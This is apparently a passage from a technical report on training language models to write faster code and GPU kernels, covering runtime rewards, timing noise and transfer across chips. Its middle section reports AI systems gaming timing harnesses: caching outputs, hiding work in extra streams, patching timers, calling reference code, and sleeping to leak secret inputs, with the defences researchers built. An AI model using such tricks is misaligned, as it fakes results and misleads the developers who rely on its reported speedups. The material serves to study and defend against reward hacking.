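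Rewarding speed only when a kernel passes every test doesn't guarantee that correct kernels score higher than incorrect ones. Mahmud and colleagues use this rule, and a kernel that compiles but fails some tests scores −2 times the share it fails, so one that passes four of five tests scores −0.4. A correct kernel that takes more than about 1.4 times as long as the original program scores −0.5 or less, before the structural score is counted. A fixed bonus of 1 for passing every test would remove nearly all of the overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect kernels.

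### Why adding runtime barely helped at Meta

In the most thorough study of these choices, Chambon and colleagues at Meta trained models to write Python solutions to programming-contest problems. They judged each solution by whether it was correct and how it ranked among human solutions to the same problem. The table shows the percentage of solutions from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that met each standard after 10,000 training steps.

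| Reward | Tests | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Original | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Correctness, then runtime | Original | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| Correctness | Original and longer | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Correctness, then runtime | Longer | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| Correct and in the fastest 30% | Original and longer | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

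This reward already counted runtime only for correct solutions. With the original tests, it raised the share of solutions in the faster half by less than one percentage point. With longer tests, it raised that share slightly more, but fewer solutions were correct. The reward in the last row used the same kind of measurement as the one above it and raised the share by almost ten points, so most of the improvement depends on how the reward uses the times.

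### Longer tests on isolated machines

The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 95% of them finished within 0.145 seconds. On tests this short, the start-up delays described earlier can hide the difference between a good algorithm and a poor one.

Chambon and colleagues therefore built a new collection of problems, DMC-Optim. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate test inputs, and they kept inputs on which correct human solutions gave the same output. They added about 430,000 tests for correctness and 353,000 larger ones for speed. The speed tests took 0.334 seconds on average, and the slowest 5% took 1.3 seconds or more.

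They also dropped problems whose speed tests all took about the same time, keeping only those where the middle half of the test times spanned at least 30% of the median. This left 1,302 of 2,723 problems, with 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation. When they trained with the top-30% reward on 1,000 problems that failed this requirement, only 9.1% of solutions were correct and in the fastest 30%, compared with 16.1% when they trained on the chosen problems. Both figures are from halfway through a normal training run. With a reward for correctness alone, the same switch lowered the result by just one point.

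Longer tests don't help if the timing is unreliable. The researchers first timed solutions on the machines that were also running the language model. They repeatedly timed unchanged solutions to 23 problems and ranked each run against stored human times. A solution's percentile rank differed between its best and worst runs by 41.2 points on average, and by 73.7 points in the worst case.

They tried to correct the local times with four kinds of formula, using 36,660 pairs of local and isolated measurements. All four predicted the isolated times of new problems worse than guessing the average. Training with local timing also failed. Seven runs that used the longer tests kept running out of memory, and none got beyond 1,620 of its planned 5,000 steps.

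The researchers solve this with a separate service that runs each test on its own processor core, with 1 GB of memory and a 10-second limit. The service's speed drifts, so they adjust the stored human times to its current speed. They also discard any solution more than 30 training steps old, because the service may have been faster or slower when it timed that solution.

If the service returns no result, the system tries again. If that fails too, it may run the program locally to check whether it is correct, but it never uses the locally measured runtime. If the program passes a speed test locally, the system records the full 10 seconds, so a service failure can't improve a solution's time. Recording 10 seconds for correctness tests too would be a mistake, because one timeout there makes the whole solution count as wrong. If one test in a thousand got no result, 14% of correct solutions with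 150 tests would be marked wrong.

### Before, during or after the run

Chambon and colleagues compared three places to apply time pressure:

- **Before the run**, by choosing which speed tests count. One version kept only tests that human solutions finished in under two seconds on average, with a matching time limit.
- **During the run**, by stopping any test that exceeds a time limit. The limit can be the same for every problem or depend on how long human solutions took.
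- **After the run**, by ranking the solution against human ones on each test and averaging the ranks.

All three can work. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter model, again as percentages of solutions.

| Where the pressure applies | Version | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Tests under 0.1 s | 46.7 | 20.2 |
| Before | Tests under 2 s | 46.9 | 29.2 |
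| During | 2-second limit | 46.6 | 22.1 |
| During | 0.5-second limit | 47.3 | 29.4 |
| After | Average rank in top 80% | 46.2 | 22.9 |
| After | Average rank in top 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 |

The choice of time limit made more difference than a program's rank against human solutions. Half of the speed tests take no more than about 0.1 seconds, so a two-second limit rarely has any effect. A half-second limit came within two points of the best ranking reward, and two runs with the same settings can differ by about that much. A fixed limit also doesn't require a large collection of human solutions during training.

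Limits can also be too strict. Some versions set a separate limit for each test, based on how fast the human solutions ran on it. These lowered the share of correct solutions by 17% to 27%, and so many groups received identical rewards that the researchers stopped the runs early.

The evaluation ranks solutions against human ones, which might have favoured the models trained on ranks. But when the researchers evaluated their models in 60 ways, including with time limits and selected tests, a model trained on a top-50% rank came within one point of the best in 58.

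Each training run used 8 to 32 GPU servers for a day or more, so the researchers could not test every possible reward in training. Instead, they screened rewards with an offline simulator, which substituted human solutions for the model's, looked up their stored runtimes and calculated the reward each would have earned. They then checked whether better solutions earned more. A reward failed if nearly every solution earned it, if almost none did, or if good and bad solutions earned about the same.

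The simulator was a useful guide, though it doesn't predict how a model will learn. Among the rewards later used for training, those that rose more steadily with solution quality in simulation tended to produce models that did better on the fastest-30% standard (a rank correlation of 0.79). The amount of noise in the simulated reward did not correlate with the result. This doesn't show that noise is harmless, because the simulations used times from the isolated service.

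### Why an all-or-nothing reward did best

The next comparison keeps the ranking method the same and changes only how correctness and speed combine into a reward.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for being both correct and fast | 46.2 | 31.3 |
| Some reward for being correct, more for also being fast | 47.6 | 29.8 |
| Some reward for being correct, plus a continuous amount for speed | 47.6 | 24.3 |
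| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8 | 25.4 |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3 | 21.8 |
| Speed only | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding speed alone produced a model that solved nothing. Rewarding the sum of correctness and speed worked better, but correctness was about ten points lower than with the all-or-nothing reward, as one would expect when fast but wrong code earns partial credit. The drop was much smaller for CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model. With the summed reward, 68.3% of its solutions were correct and 49.9% were both correct and in the faster half, compared with 70.2% and 50.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, so it probably has fewer chances to earn reward for them.

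The continuous reward contains the most information about speed, but the model learned less from it than from a simple threshold. Chambon and colleagues think that coarse rewards filter out timing noise. If two solutions are equally fast and both well inside the top 30%, a threshold gives them the same reward, while a continuous reward gives more to whichever happened to run faster when timed. The balance between correctness and speed also seems to matter. When they reduced the part of the continuous reward that depends on speed from a half to a third and then a quarter, the share in the faster half fell from 24.3% to 21.9% and then 21.4%.

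Du and colleagues view noise more favourably, suggesting that a moderate amount may help GRPO by keeping the rewards in a group from being identical. But when the programs are equally fast, the differences in reward are random, and the model can learn nothing useful from them. The standard form of GRPO, which Du and colleagues use, makes this worse because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Random differences of 1% then produce advantages as large as real differences of 50%. Chambon and colleagues leave out this division, partly for this reason.

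However, thresholds often give every solution in a group the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from that group. Early in training, this could affect 40% to 50% of groups. The researchers compensated by generating more solutions per problem and using larger batches. Larger batches alone raised the share of solutions in the faster half by up to 35%.

### What the larger models learned

With the top-30% reward, the share of CWM's solutions that were both correct and as fast as the faster half of human solutions rose from 30.7% to 50.4%. The table shows the effects of the new tests and the reward separately.

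| Model | Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM 32B | Correctness, original tests | 69.8 | 30.7 | 13.7 |
| CWM 32B | Correctness, with new tests | 71.5 | 35.6 | 17.1 |
| CWM 32B | Correct and in the fastest 30% | 70.2 | 50.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Correctness, original tests | 54.8 | 21.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Correctness, with new tests | 60.0 | 28.7 | 14.2 |
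| Qwen 2.5 32B | Correct and in the fastest 30% | 55.7 | 39.6 | 24.2 |

About 5 of the 20 points CWM gained in the faster half come from the tests, and the other 15 from the reward. These gains are far larger than the variation between runs. Training for correctness alone doesn't produce them. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of training with the original tests, the larger Qwen model's share of correct solutions rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, while its share in the faster half fell from 22.2% to 21.1%.

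Chambon and colleagues' method preserves correctness, as they say, when compared with the original tests, but the larger Qwen model solved 4.3 points fewer problems with it than with the new tests and a plain correctness reward. With a reward that gave some credit for slow correct solutions, the model solved 59.3% of problems, nearly as many as with the plain reward, and 37.6% of solutions were still in the faster half. This reward may be the better choice for a developer who can't risk losing correct programs.

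Correctness also fell on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems with short tests, where the researchers imposed no time limit. CWM's share of correct solutions dropped from 56.4% to 53.9% overall and from 29.8% to 25.8% on the hard problems. Its typical correct solution was faster than the ordinary model's in 83% of comparisons.

To find out how the programs had changed, the researchers took the fastest of 20 solutions from each version of CWM. On 224 of the 302 evaluation problems, both versions had a correct solution and one was clearly faster. The speed-trained model won 200 of these. Another language model then compared each pair of programs and classified the main reason for the difference. It gave usable answers for 174 pairs:

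- In 47%, the speed-trained model won by reading input or writing output more efficiently.
- In 34%, it won through small savings, such as stopping a loop early or not storing an intermediate result.
- In 6%, it refined the algorithm, and in another 6% it used a mathematical shortcut.
- In 3%, it chose a better data structure or an entirely different algorithm.

The speed-trained model won with a better complexity class in 13% of the pairs, meaning that its code's running time grows more slowly as the input gets larger, for example in proportion to $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$. The fastest human solutions won this way in 22% of pairs against the same ordinary model. These percentages leave out every pair that the judging model couldn't classify, which may include many of the subtler improvements. A manual check found that 95% of the judging model's classifications were correct.

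In direct comparisons, humans still had the faster program on 153 of 227 problems. They won with a better complexity class in 16% of classified pairs, and the model in 7%.

Most of the learned savings were therefore small. A program that moves into the top 30% by reading its input faster receives the same reward as one that gets there with a better algorithm, and the first change is easier to find. The models also tended to remove class wrappers and other interface code. This speeds a program up slightly, but outside the training tests, other software may need that code to call the program.

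### Faster than the starting program, but slower than people

Du and colleagues' model, Afterburner, improves existing code over repeated rounds. In each round, it receives a program with its measured time and memory use and writes a new version, and the system keeps the better of the two. The table compares Afterburner after eight rounds with the three-billion-parameter Qwen model it started from, on 300 problems that each have many human solutions.

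| Result | Original model | Afterburner |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than every human solution | 0.67% | 8.00% |
| Within the human range | 27.00% | 46.33% |
| Slower than every human solution | 0.33% | 7.33% |
| Incorrect | 72.00% | 38.33% |

The number of problems on which the solution was slower than every human one rose from 1 to 22. Part of this increase comes from solving more problems, because only a correct solution can count as slow. But the share of correct solutions that were this slow also rose, from 1.2% to 11.9%. Du and colleagues see this as a drawback of exploring more widely, which also produced the 24 solutions that were faster than every human one.

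The reward may have contributed. If the starting program takes $T_{\text{in}}$ seconds and the new one takes $T_{\text{out}}$, the efficiency score for running time is

$$\tanh\left(\frac{T_{\text{in}} - T_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{in}}}\right)$$

where the function $\tanh$ keeps the score between −1 and 1. Cutting a program from 60 seconds to 6 scores 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.76. It scores 0.72 even if every human solution takes less than a second. Meta's ranking reward would give this program nothing for speed, because it compares the program with human solutions and not with its own starting point.

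Another possible explanation is that the newly solved problems are harder, and the model finds correct but inefficient solutions to them. Comparing the two models on only the 84 problems that the original model could already solve would test this. If Afterburner's solutions to those problems are rarely slower than every human solution, the cause is the harder problems, not the reward.

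## How do learned optimisers cheat a timing test?

A timing harness reads a clock before and after running a candidate program, and checks the program's output. The rewards in the previous section all treat the difference between the two readings as the time the program needed for its work. But passing the test shows only that an acceptable output appeared and that little time passed on the harness's clock. A program can meet both conditions without doing the work any faster, and training will make such programs more common. Raising the reward without doing what the developers meant it to measure is called reward hacking.

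If a kernel and its reference both take 10 milliseconds, but the kernel does 9.5 milliseconds of its work while the clock isn't running, the harness records 0.5 milliseconds and a 20-fold speedup. Users still wait 10 milliseconds. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because every run has the same error.

### How a program can stop the clock early

Some programs reuse earlier outputs. Test harnesses often run a program many times on the same input to reduce noise in the timing measurements. The program can calculate the answer on the first run, store it, and return the stored copy on later runs.

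GPU programs can also move work outside the timed interval. The CPU adds kernels to a queue, which CUDA calls a stream, without waiting for the GPU to run them. Many harnesses put one time marker in the main stream before the program's kernels and another after them. If the program sends its kernels to a different stream, the GPU can reach the second marker almost immediately, before most of the work is done. A variant returns a placeholder that calculates its contents only when other code reads them, which first happens in the correctness check, after timing has ended.

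A program may call the reference implementation, the correct but often slow version that comes with the task, instead of containing a new kernel. This gives the right answer at about the reference's speed, so the program earns any reward given for correctness. Programs can also interfere with the test itself. Python code can replace other Python functions as it runs, including the one that reports elapsed time.

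A program can do less work than the task requires, for example by processing a smaller batch or using less precise numbers. This sometimes passes because the check has to allow small errors, since legitimate optimisations such as adding numbers in a different order change the rounding. Suppose the task is to add up a million random numbers between 0 and 1, and the check accepts any answer within 0.1%. The total is nearly always close to 500,000, so a program that ignores its input and returns 500,000 will pass about 92% of the time.

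### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used existing language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that the system produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's.

Outside users soon found that some of these speedups were false. One reported that Sakana's system made training three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in the code. Sakana said in a correction, reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as well as other exploits in the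 benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened its harness and promised to revise its paper and results.

Evolutionary search can find a flaw like this without retraining the language model, because it keeps the highest-scoring programs and builds later ones on them.

### Kevin and CUDA-L1

Under reinforcement learning, the model also learns the exploit and can use it on new tasks. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write kernels for KernelBench tasks. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, and an incorrect one earned nothing. A program that just called PyTorch therefore earned about 1.3.

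In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote many programs that relied on the PyTorch code they were meant to replace. Some copied that code or inherited it from the reference. Others wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write correct kernels, the copies may be the only programs that earn any reward. If one of 16 programs is a copy and the other 15 fail, the standard form of GRPO gives the copy an advantage of nearly 4 and each failure about −0.25. If one of the 15 were instead a real kernel twice as fast as PyTorch, it would get an advantage of about 3.3, and the copy's would fall to about 1.7.

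The researchers therefore switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, but it learned a subtler shortcut. On tasks that combine several operations, it merged the simple ones into its own kernel and used PyTorch for the convolution, the operation most worth optimising. The researchers then gave zero reward to any program that contained PyTorch's operators, an error handler or Python's `pass` statement. These rules are easy to enforce, but they also reject legitimate kernels that include an error handler.

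They also fixed a bug in KernelBench's harness, which ran the reference just before the candidate. The candidate's output could be placed in the memory that the reference had just used, which still held the right answer, so a kernel that calculated only part of the output would pass. Running the candidate first removes the problem. After training, the model solved 82% of 100 new tasks, up from 56%, and its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10, counting the best of 16 attempts at each task.

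Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained on KernelBench in *CUDA-L1*. To reduce noise, they gave each measurement its own GPU, spent 30 minutes on each candidate, and remeasured surprisingly large speedups on another GPU. These precautions don't expose a program that hides its work in a second stream, because it does so on every run and every GPU. In their first version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) did this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18×. With the final version, the average speedup was 3.12× and the median 1.42×.

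The model also learned to shrink the task's dimensions and to return stored results when an input's memory address matched an earlier one. Stored results should have failed the correctness check, but a few were close enough to pass. GitHub users, not the researchers, discovered that some programs returned placeholders.

Li and colleagues found that prompt instructions were not enough to prevent the timing exploit, so they changed the harness to wait for the program's extra streams before stopping the clock. They also required the output to be an ordinary array with memory behind it. When a reward suddenly jumps, a second language model inspects the code, using the three most similar known exploits as examples.

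Finally, they limit each reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the mean speedup is 2 with a standard deviation of 2, a false speedup of 18 earns the same reward as a real one of 5. This makes an undetected exploit less influential, but training still reinforces it. They justify the 1.5 by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, but the limit is measured in standard deviations, not speedups.

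### How often agents do it

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) ran an optimising agent on 235 GPU problems taken from real AI models. Their checks for exploits rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
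| Hiding work in another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others | 29 | 0.7% |

The true rate could be higher or lower, because checks can miss exploits and can also reject honest programs.

One exploit used a CUDA graph, which records GPU operations so that a program can replay them quickly. The kernel ran during the recording and filled the output with correct values, but the graph didn't capture it, so each timed replay did nothing and finished almost instantly. A programmer could easily write the same bug by accident.

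### 5,309 times as fast, or 20

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference a single safeguard can make. The benchmark has 722 kernels and a separate judge that grades the agents' programs. When the researchers loosened the rules, agents exploited the change.

One task is to add up the numbers in an array. A program written by the language model Qwen3.8-27B scored a speedup of 5,309 when every run used the same input, but 20 when the inputs were new. The program stored the total together with the array's memory address and a few of its elements, and returned the stored total if these matched on the next call.

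The program contained a fast way to sum an array. If the baseline takes one second, the program needs 50 milliseconds to calculate the total but only 0.19 milliseconds to look up a stored total. The lookup would be unsafe even for a user who keeps summing the same array, because the program checks only a small sample of the elements and returns the old total if an element outside that sample changes.

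Under the full rules, grading works like this:

1. While working, the agent can submit a program to a scoring tool, which tests it on secret inputs and returns only a speedup.
2. The judge grades the final program on a different set of secret inputs, which vary in size and content.
3. The timed runs rotate through several inputs (four in the experiments), so a result stored from the previous run fails the check.
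4. The judge waits for all work on the device to finish before it stops the clock.
5. Automatic checks flag implausible speeds, use of the wrong device, and code that sleeps, reads timers, opens files or loads other code. A person then inspects the flagged programs.

The checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, or about 0.5%, for inspection. These weren't confirmed exploits, and the models and tasks were different from Nvidia's, so the low rate doesn't show that these agents cheated far less than Nvidia's.

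In one task, the best approach depended on a setting and the size of the input, both of which were secret. A Qwen3.8-27B agent submitted code that slept for a time calculated from both values, so that the agent could work them out from the reported speedup. This gained it nothing, because the final grade used new inputs, and its final program was about as fast as the baseline. An honest solution by another model, Kimi-K2.7, was 34.6 times as fast. In two other cases, the GPU was visible during CPU tests, and programs loaded hidden GPU code and ran the work on the GPU.

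Stored outputs have also inflated speedups in an ordinary optimisation project. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, had a team of agents write kernels for a fused mixture-of-experts layer, the part of a language model that sends each token to a few of many small networks. Some early runs reported speedups above 1,000 times. The harness had reused the same memory addresses for its inputs, and the agents had added a cache that recognised those addresses and returned stored outputs.

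Luo and colleagues then put rules against such caches in every agent's instructions. If a cache would be useful in deployment, the agent has to report the speed with and without it. The final kernel was 92.68 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. Nobody on the team reviewed the kernel code, but a contest's official evaluation measured the kernel at 1.71 times the speed of an expert library's version, so at least that much of the gain appears real.

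### What each defence catches and misses

The best defence against code that returns stored outputs is to give each timed run an input with new contents as well as a new address. Lin and colleagues copy the input to a new address before every timed run, which defeats a cache that identifies inputs only by address. A cache that identifies inputs by a few of their elements would still work, so Lin and colleagues rely on a language model to spot it in the code.

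The number of checks also matters. Li and colleagues test each program on 1,000 random inputs, where earlier work used five. In the million-number example, a program that always returns 500,000 would pass five checks about 65% of the time and 1,000 checks practically never. Even careful checks miss some errors. When Budanaz and colleagues corrupted the output of their scientific kernels in 17 ways, their original tolerance accepted up to 7.0% of the wrong outputs. Adding a check on the whole output cut this to at most 3.2%.

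Physical limits on speed can expose a cheat even when nobody knows how it works. A chip can only do so many calculations and move so much data per second, which gives a minimum time:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{peak calculations per second}}, \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

For one of Lin and colleagues' problems, the minimum possible time is 0.06 milliseconds, so they would investigate a reported time of 0.01 milliseconds. But if a legitimate kernel takes 0.6 milliseconds, a cheat could produce a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds, a false sixfold speedup, without falling below the minimum. A legitimate kernel may also beat the minimum by skipping work because of what an array contains, since they calculate the minimum from the shapes of the arrays and not their contents.

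Budanaz and colleagues also treat any speedup above 2,000-fold on a CPU, or 16,000-fold on a GPU, as suspect. The 5,309-fold speedup is above the CPU limit and would be flagged. But looking up a stored total takes about the same time whatever the array's length. If the array had been a fifth as long, the false speedup would have been roughly 1,000-fold, too low for this check to flag.

Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process, which protects the harness and other submissions from tampering. The program still shares that process with the functions that time it, so Lin and colleagues check that those functions are in the same place in memory before and after the run. They also ban extra streams completely, even for programs that would use them legitimately.

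A replay check tests whether a program's output depends on its own kernel. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) ask models to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programming. Their harness runs the program once and saves the output, then replaces the Triton kernel with one that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output is the same, the kernel contributed nothing. Together with checks of the source code and the GPU's activity log, this caught 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt at each task and 30 when they had five. The log check works only on Nvidia hardware. The replay check would miss a program that does one trivial step in its own kernel and leaves the rest to a library, because replacing the kernel would still change the output.

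Judge models read the code and can recognise tricks that a fixed rule would miss. Lin and colleagues use one on every submission, whereas Li and colleagues use theirs only when the reward jumps suddenly, so an exploit that gains only a few per cent may never be checked. Some submissions in *SOL-ExecBench* contained precompiled machine code disguised as text, which a judge can't read as source code. If the judge's verdict affects the reward, it becomes another proxy, and a policy may learn to write exploits that the judge accepts.

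Manual review is the most flexible defence and the slowest. Lin and colleagues reserve it for programs that might become a new baseline. In its final training run, Kevin generated up to 512 kernels per step for 40 steps, or up to about 20,000 kernels. At two minutes each, one person would need about 17 working weeks to read that many.

Developers can also attack their own tests before training on them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models the descriptions of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents, and found that the models could exploit 323 of the tasks (16%). They propose a loop that alternates between finding exploits and repairing the checks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures exploits that nobody has identified by comparing an agent's visible score with its results on hidden tasks.

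### When the task is at fault

Some very large speedups are legitimate because the reference does unnecessary work. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference performs a full matrix multiplication, but Li and colleagues' model replaced it with one multiplication per element, which is 64 times as fast and gives the right answer for every input.

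Luo and colleagues' largest speedup, 1,101x, comes partly from a similar saving. The task is to score a list of tokens and return the best 2,048. In 69 of the 128 test cases, the list had no more than 2,048 tokens, so they all qualified and the new kernel skipped the scoring. This speedup is therefore real, unlike the speedup above 1,000x reported for another of their kernels. The average still depends on the mix of test cases, since the speedups were only 107x to 756x on the longer lists.

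On 18 tasks that Budanaz and colleagues adopted from earlier benchmarks, a program could pass while ignoring its input. The answer might be the same for any valid input, for example because the last step divides a number by itself. Removing the earlier steps is then a correct optimisation, and the fault is in the task's design. Or the answer might be constant only for the test inputs, perhaps because the program sets negative numbers to zero and the test produces only negative numbers. Removing the work would then give wrong answers for other inputs, so the test needs better ones.

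Budanaz and colleagues found a case in between. The task was to find the first number in an array above a threshold. Agents could read the code that generated example inputs, which always put the only match between 40% and 70% of the way through. Twelve final programs searched that part first, and so gave the wrong answer if there was an earlier match. The written task didn't permit this, but every example did. After the researchers added an earlier match to every test, the judge rejected 35 of 84 programs, 33 of them because of that match. (Programs can also fail on new inputs without any exploit, which the next section covers.)

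Tests that contradict the instructions can leave a model with hardly any honest way to pass. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes nine programming problems with ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, such as one that expects a zero where the instructions require positive integers. Reward hacking was much more common on these problems than on the others. A developer who penalises the model without repairing the tests punishes it for following one of two conflicting instructions.

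Whether a shortcut is acceptable can also depend on the developer's purpose. Leaving a convolution to PyTorch is sensible if the aim is a fast program, since the library's version may be hard to beat. Baronio and colleagues wanted to teach a model to write kernels, so for them this shortcut defeated the purpose. Lin and colleagues allow less precise calculations if the result still meets a tight tolerance. They also removed problems that their agent could speed up by exploiting an ambiguity in the instructions.

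### Does the habit spread?

A model that learns to exploit a timing harness might also become more inclined to seek reward in other settings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often, so reward-seeking grew during training. But reinforcement learning might have the same effect even if every test were sound. To isolate the effect of exploitable rewards, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same kernel tasks, one with a harness that is easy to exploit and one with a secure harness, and then use the paper's method to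 measure reward-seeking in both.

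## Does a speedup on the training machine carry over to other machines and inputs?

Even a precise timing that hasn't been gamed is measured with a particular processor, set of inputs, baseline and surrounding program, and users may have different ones. For example, AlphaDev's small sorting routines were much faster on Skylake, but most of the longer floating-point sorts that used them became slightly slower. Google's production tests of MLGO policies avoid this problem by measuring the applications themselves, but few developers can do that during training.

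### AlphaTensor on two chips

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a forerunner of AlphaDev, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) tested whether its speedups carry over between machines by tuning algorithms for each of two chips and running them on the other.

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two large blocks takes much more work than adding them, so the number of multiplications is a sensible proxy for time. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two matrices, each divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks, with 49 block multiplications instead of 64.

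In AlphaTensor's game, each move adds one multiplication and earns a reward of −1. AlphaTensor wins when its moves add up to exactly the right product, so a winning algorithm is guaranteed to be correct without testing. It multiplied a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 multiplications, down from the previous record of 80. For 4×4 matrices, it needed 47 in arithmetic modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0), but in ordinary arithmetic it only matched Strassen's 49. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a later system, AlphaEvolve, had found a method that uses 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

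Strassen's method cuts the number of block multiplications from 64 to 49, which would make the program 31% faster if they took all the time. On an Nvidia V100 GPU, it was only 4.3% faster than the standard routine for matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. For matrices with 20,480 rows and columns, it was 21.3% faster with the same number of block multiplications, because additions take a smaller share of the time as the blocks grow.

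Fawzi and colleagues therefore added measured runtime to the reward. When AlphaTensor completes a correct algorithm, it also receives

$$5 \times \left(\frac{T_{\text{Strassen}}}{T_{\text{new}}} - 0.8\right)$$

where each $T$ is a running time on the target chip. If one algorithm's speedup over Strassen's method is 0.2 higher than another's, it earns as much extra reward as it would for saving one multiplication. Fawzi and colleagues kept the count in the reward because it helped the agent learn, and switched on the runtime part only once AlphaTensor was finding algorithms with low counts.

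They tuned one algorithm for the V100 and one for a TPU v2, Google's AI chip, both at size 8,192. They later tuned another for the TPU at size 16,384. The table shows how much faster each was than the standard routine.

| Matrix size | GPU: Strassen | GPU: tuned at 8,192 | TPU: Strassen | TPU: tuned at 8,192 | TPU: tuned at 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
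| 12,288 | 10.1% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 16,384 | 13.8% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

The algorithms tuned for matrices of size 8,192 have the same theoretical complexity as Strassen's method and use more additions, so counting operations would not have favoured them. They are faster because the XLA compiler can merge their operations more effectively. Their speedup therefore depends on the compiler as well as the chip, and a new version of XLA might change it.

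Much of the speedup disappeared when each algorithm ran on the other chip. At size 8,192, Fawzi and colleagues measured speedups of 2.8% (apparently the GPU algorithm on the TPU) and 4.4% (the TPU algorithm on the GPU). Even if those figures are the other way round, neither algorithm was meaningfully faster than Strassen's method on the chip it wasn't tuned for. The GPU tests used 32-bit numbers and the TPU tests used 16-bit ones, so the change of chip may not explain the whole loss.

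Changing the matrix size reduced the speedup less. On the TPU, the algorithm tuned for size 8,192 gained 11.2 percentage points at size 16,384, compared with 13.5 for one tuned at 16,384. But all the sizes tested were at least 8,192. Additions take a larger share of the time on much smaller matrices, so the speedup could easily become a slowdown.

The timings also exclude the time spent moving the matrices to and from the GPU's memory, splitting them into blocks and reassembling the result. Fawzi and colleagues argue that most users do many multiplications in a row, so moving the data adds little time to each one, and that a custom implementation could make the splitting take almost no time. Someone who multiplies two matrices only once would benefit less.

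Kernels that aren't tuned for any chip can also do better on one than on another. *KernelBench* (2025) tested kernels that the language model DeepSeek R1 wrote in one attempt, with no information about the hardware. On tasks that combine several operations, 36% were correct and faster than PyTorch on an Nvidia L40S GPU, and 47% on an A10G. On single operations, the kernels that beat PyTorch on the L40S had similar speedups on other GPUs. PyTorch's speed also changes with the hardware, so a higher percentage could reflect a weaker baseline rather than better kernels.

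### Inputs that the timing didn't include

A profile or a set of timed inputs weights each part of a program by its share of the running time. Suppose a program has two modes, and the timed inputs spend 90% of their time in the first. If a policy makes the first mode take 10% less time and the second take 10% more, the measured time falls by 8%. That measurement is accurate, but for a user who spends 90% of the time in the second mode, the running time rises by 8%. Input size can have the same effect. Kennelly's vector routine, described earlier, was much faster on long lists and about three times slower on a single number.

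For GPU kernels, the main question is whether a speedup carries over to input arrays of other shapes. KernelBench tests each kernel on one fixed shape, which the model can see while it writes the code. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) defends this practice because the best choices of how many threads to use, how to divide the data into tiles and how much to load at once depend on the dimensions. The paper gives an example of a specialised kernel that is 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, and argues that testing it on other shapes would measure robustness instead of optimisation. It does not accept kernels that exploit the values in the arrays, such as one that returns the input unchanged because every test value happens to be positive, which gives wrong answers on other valid inputs.

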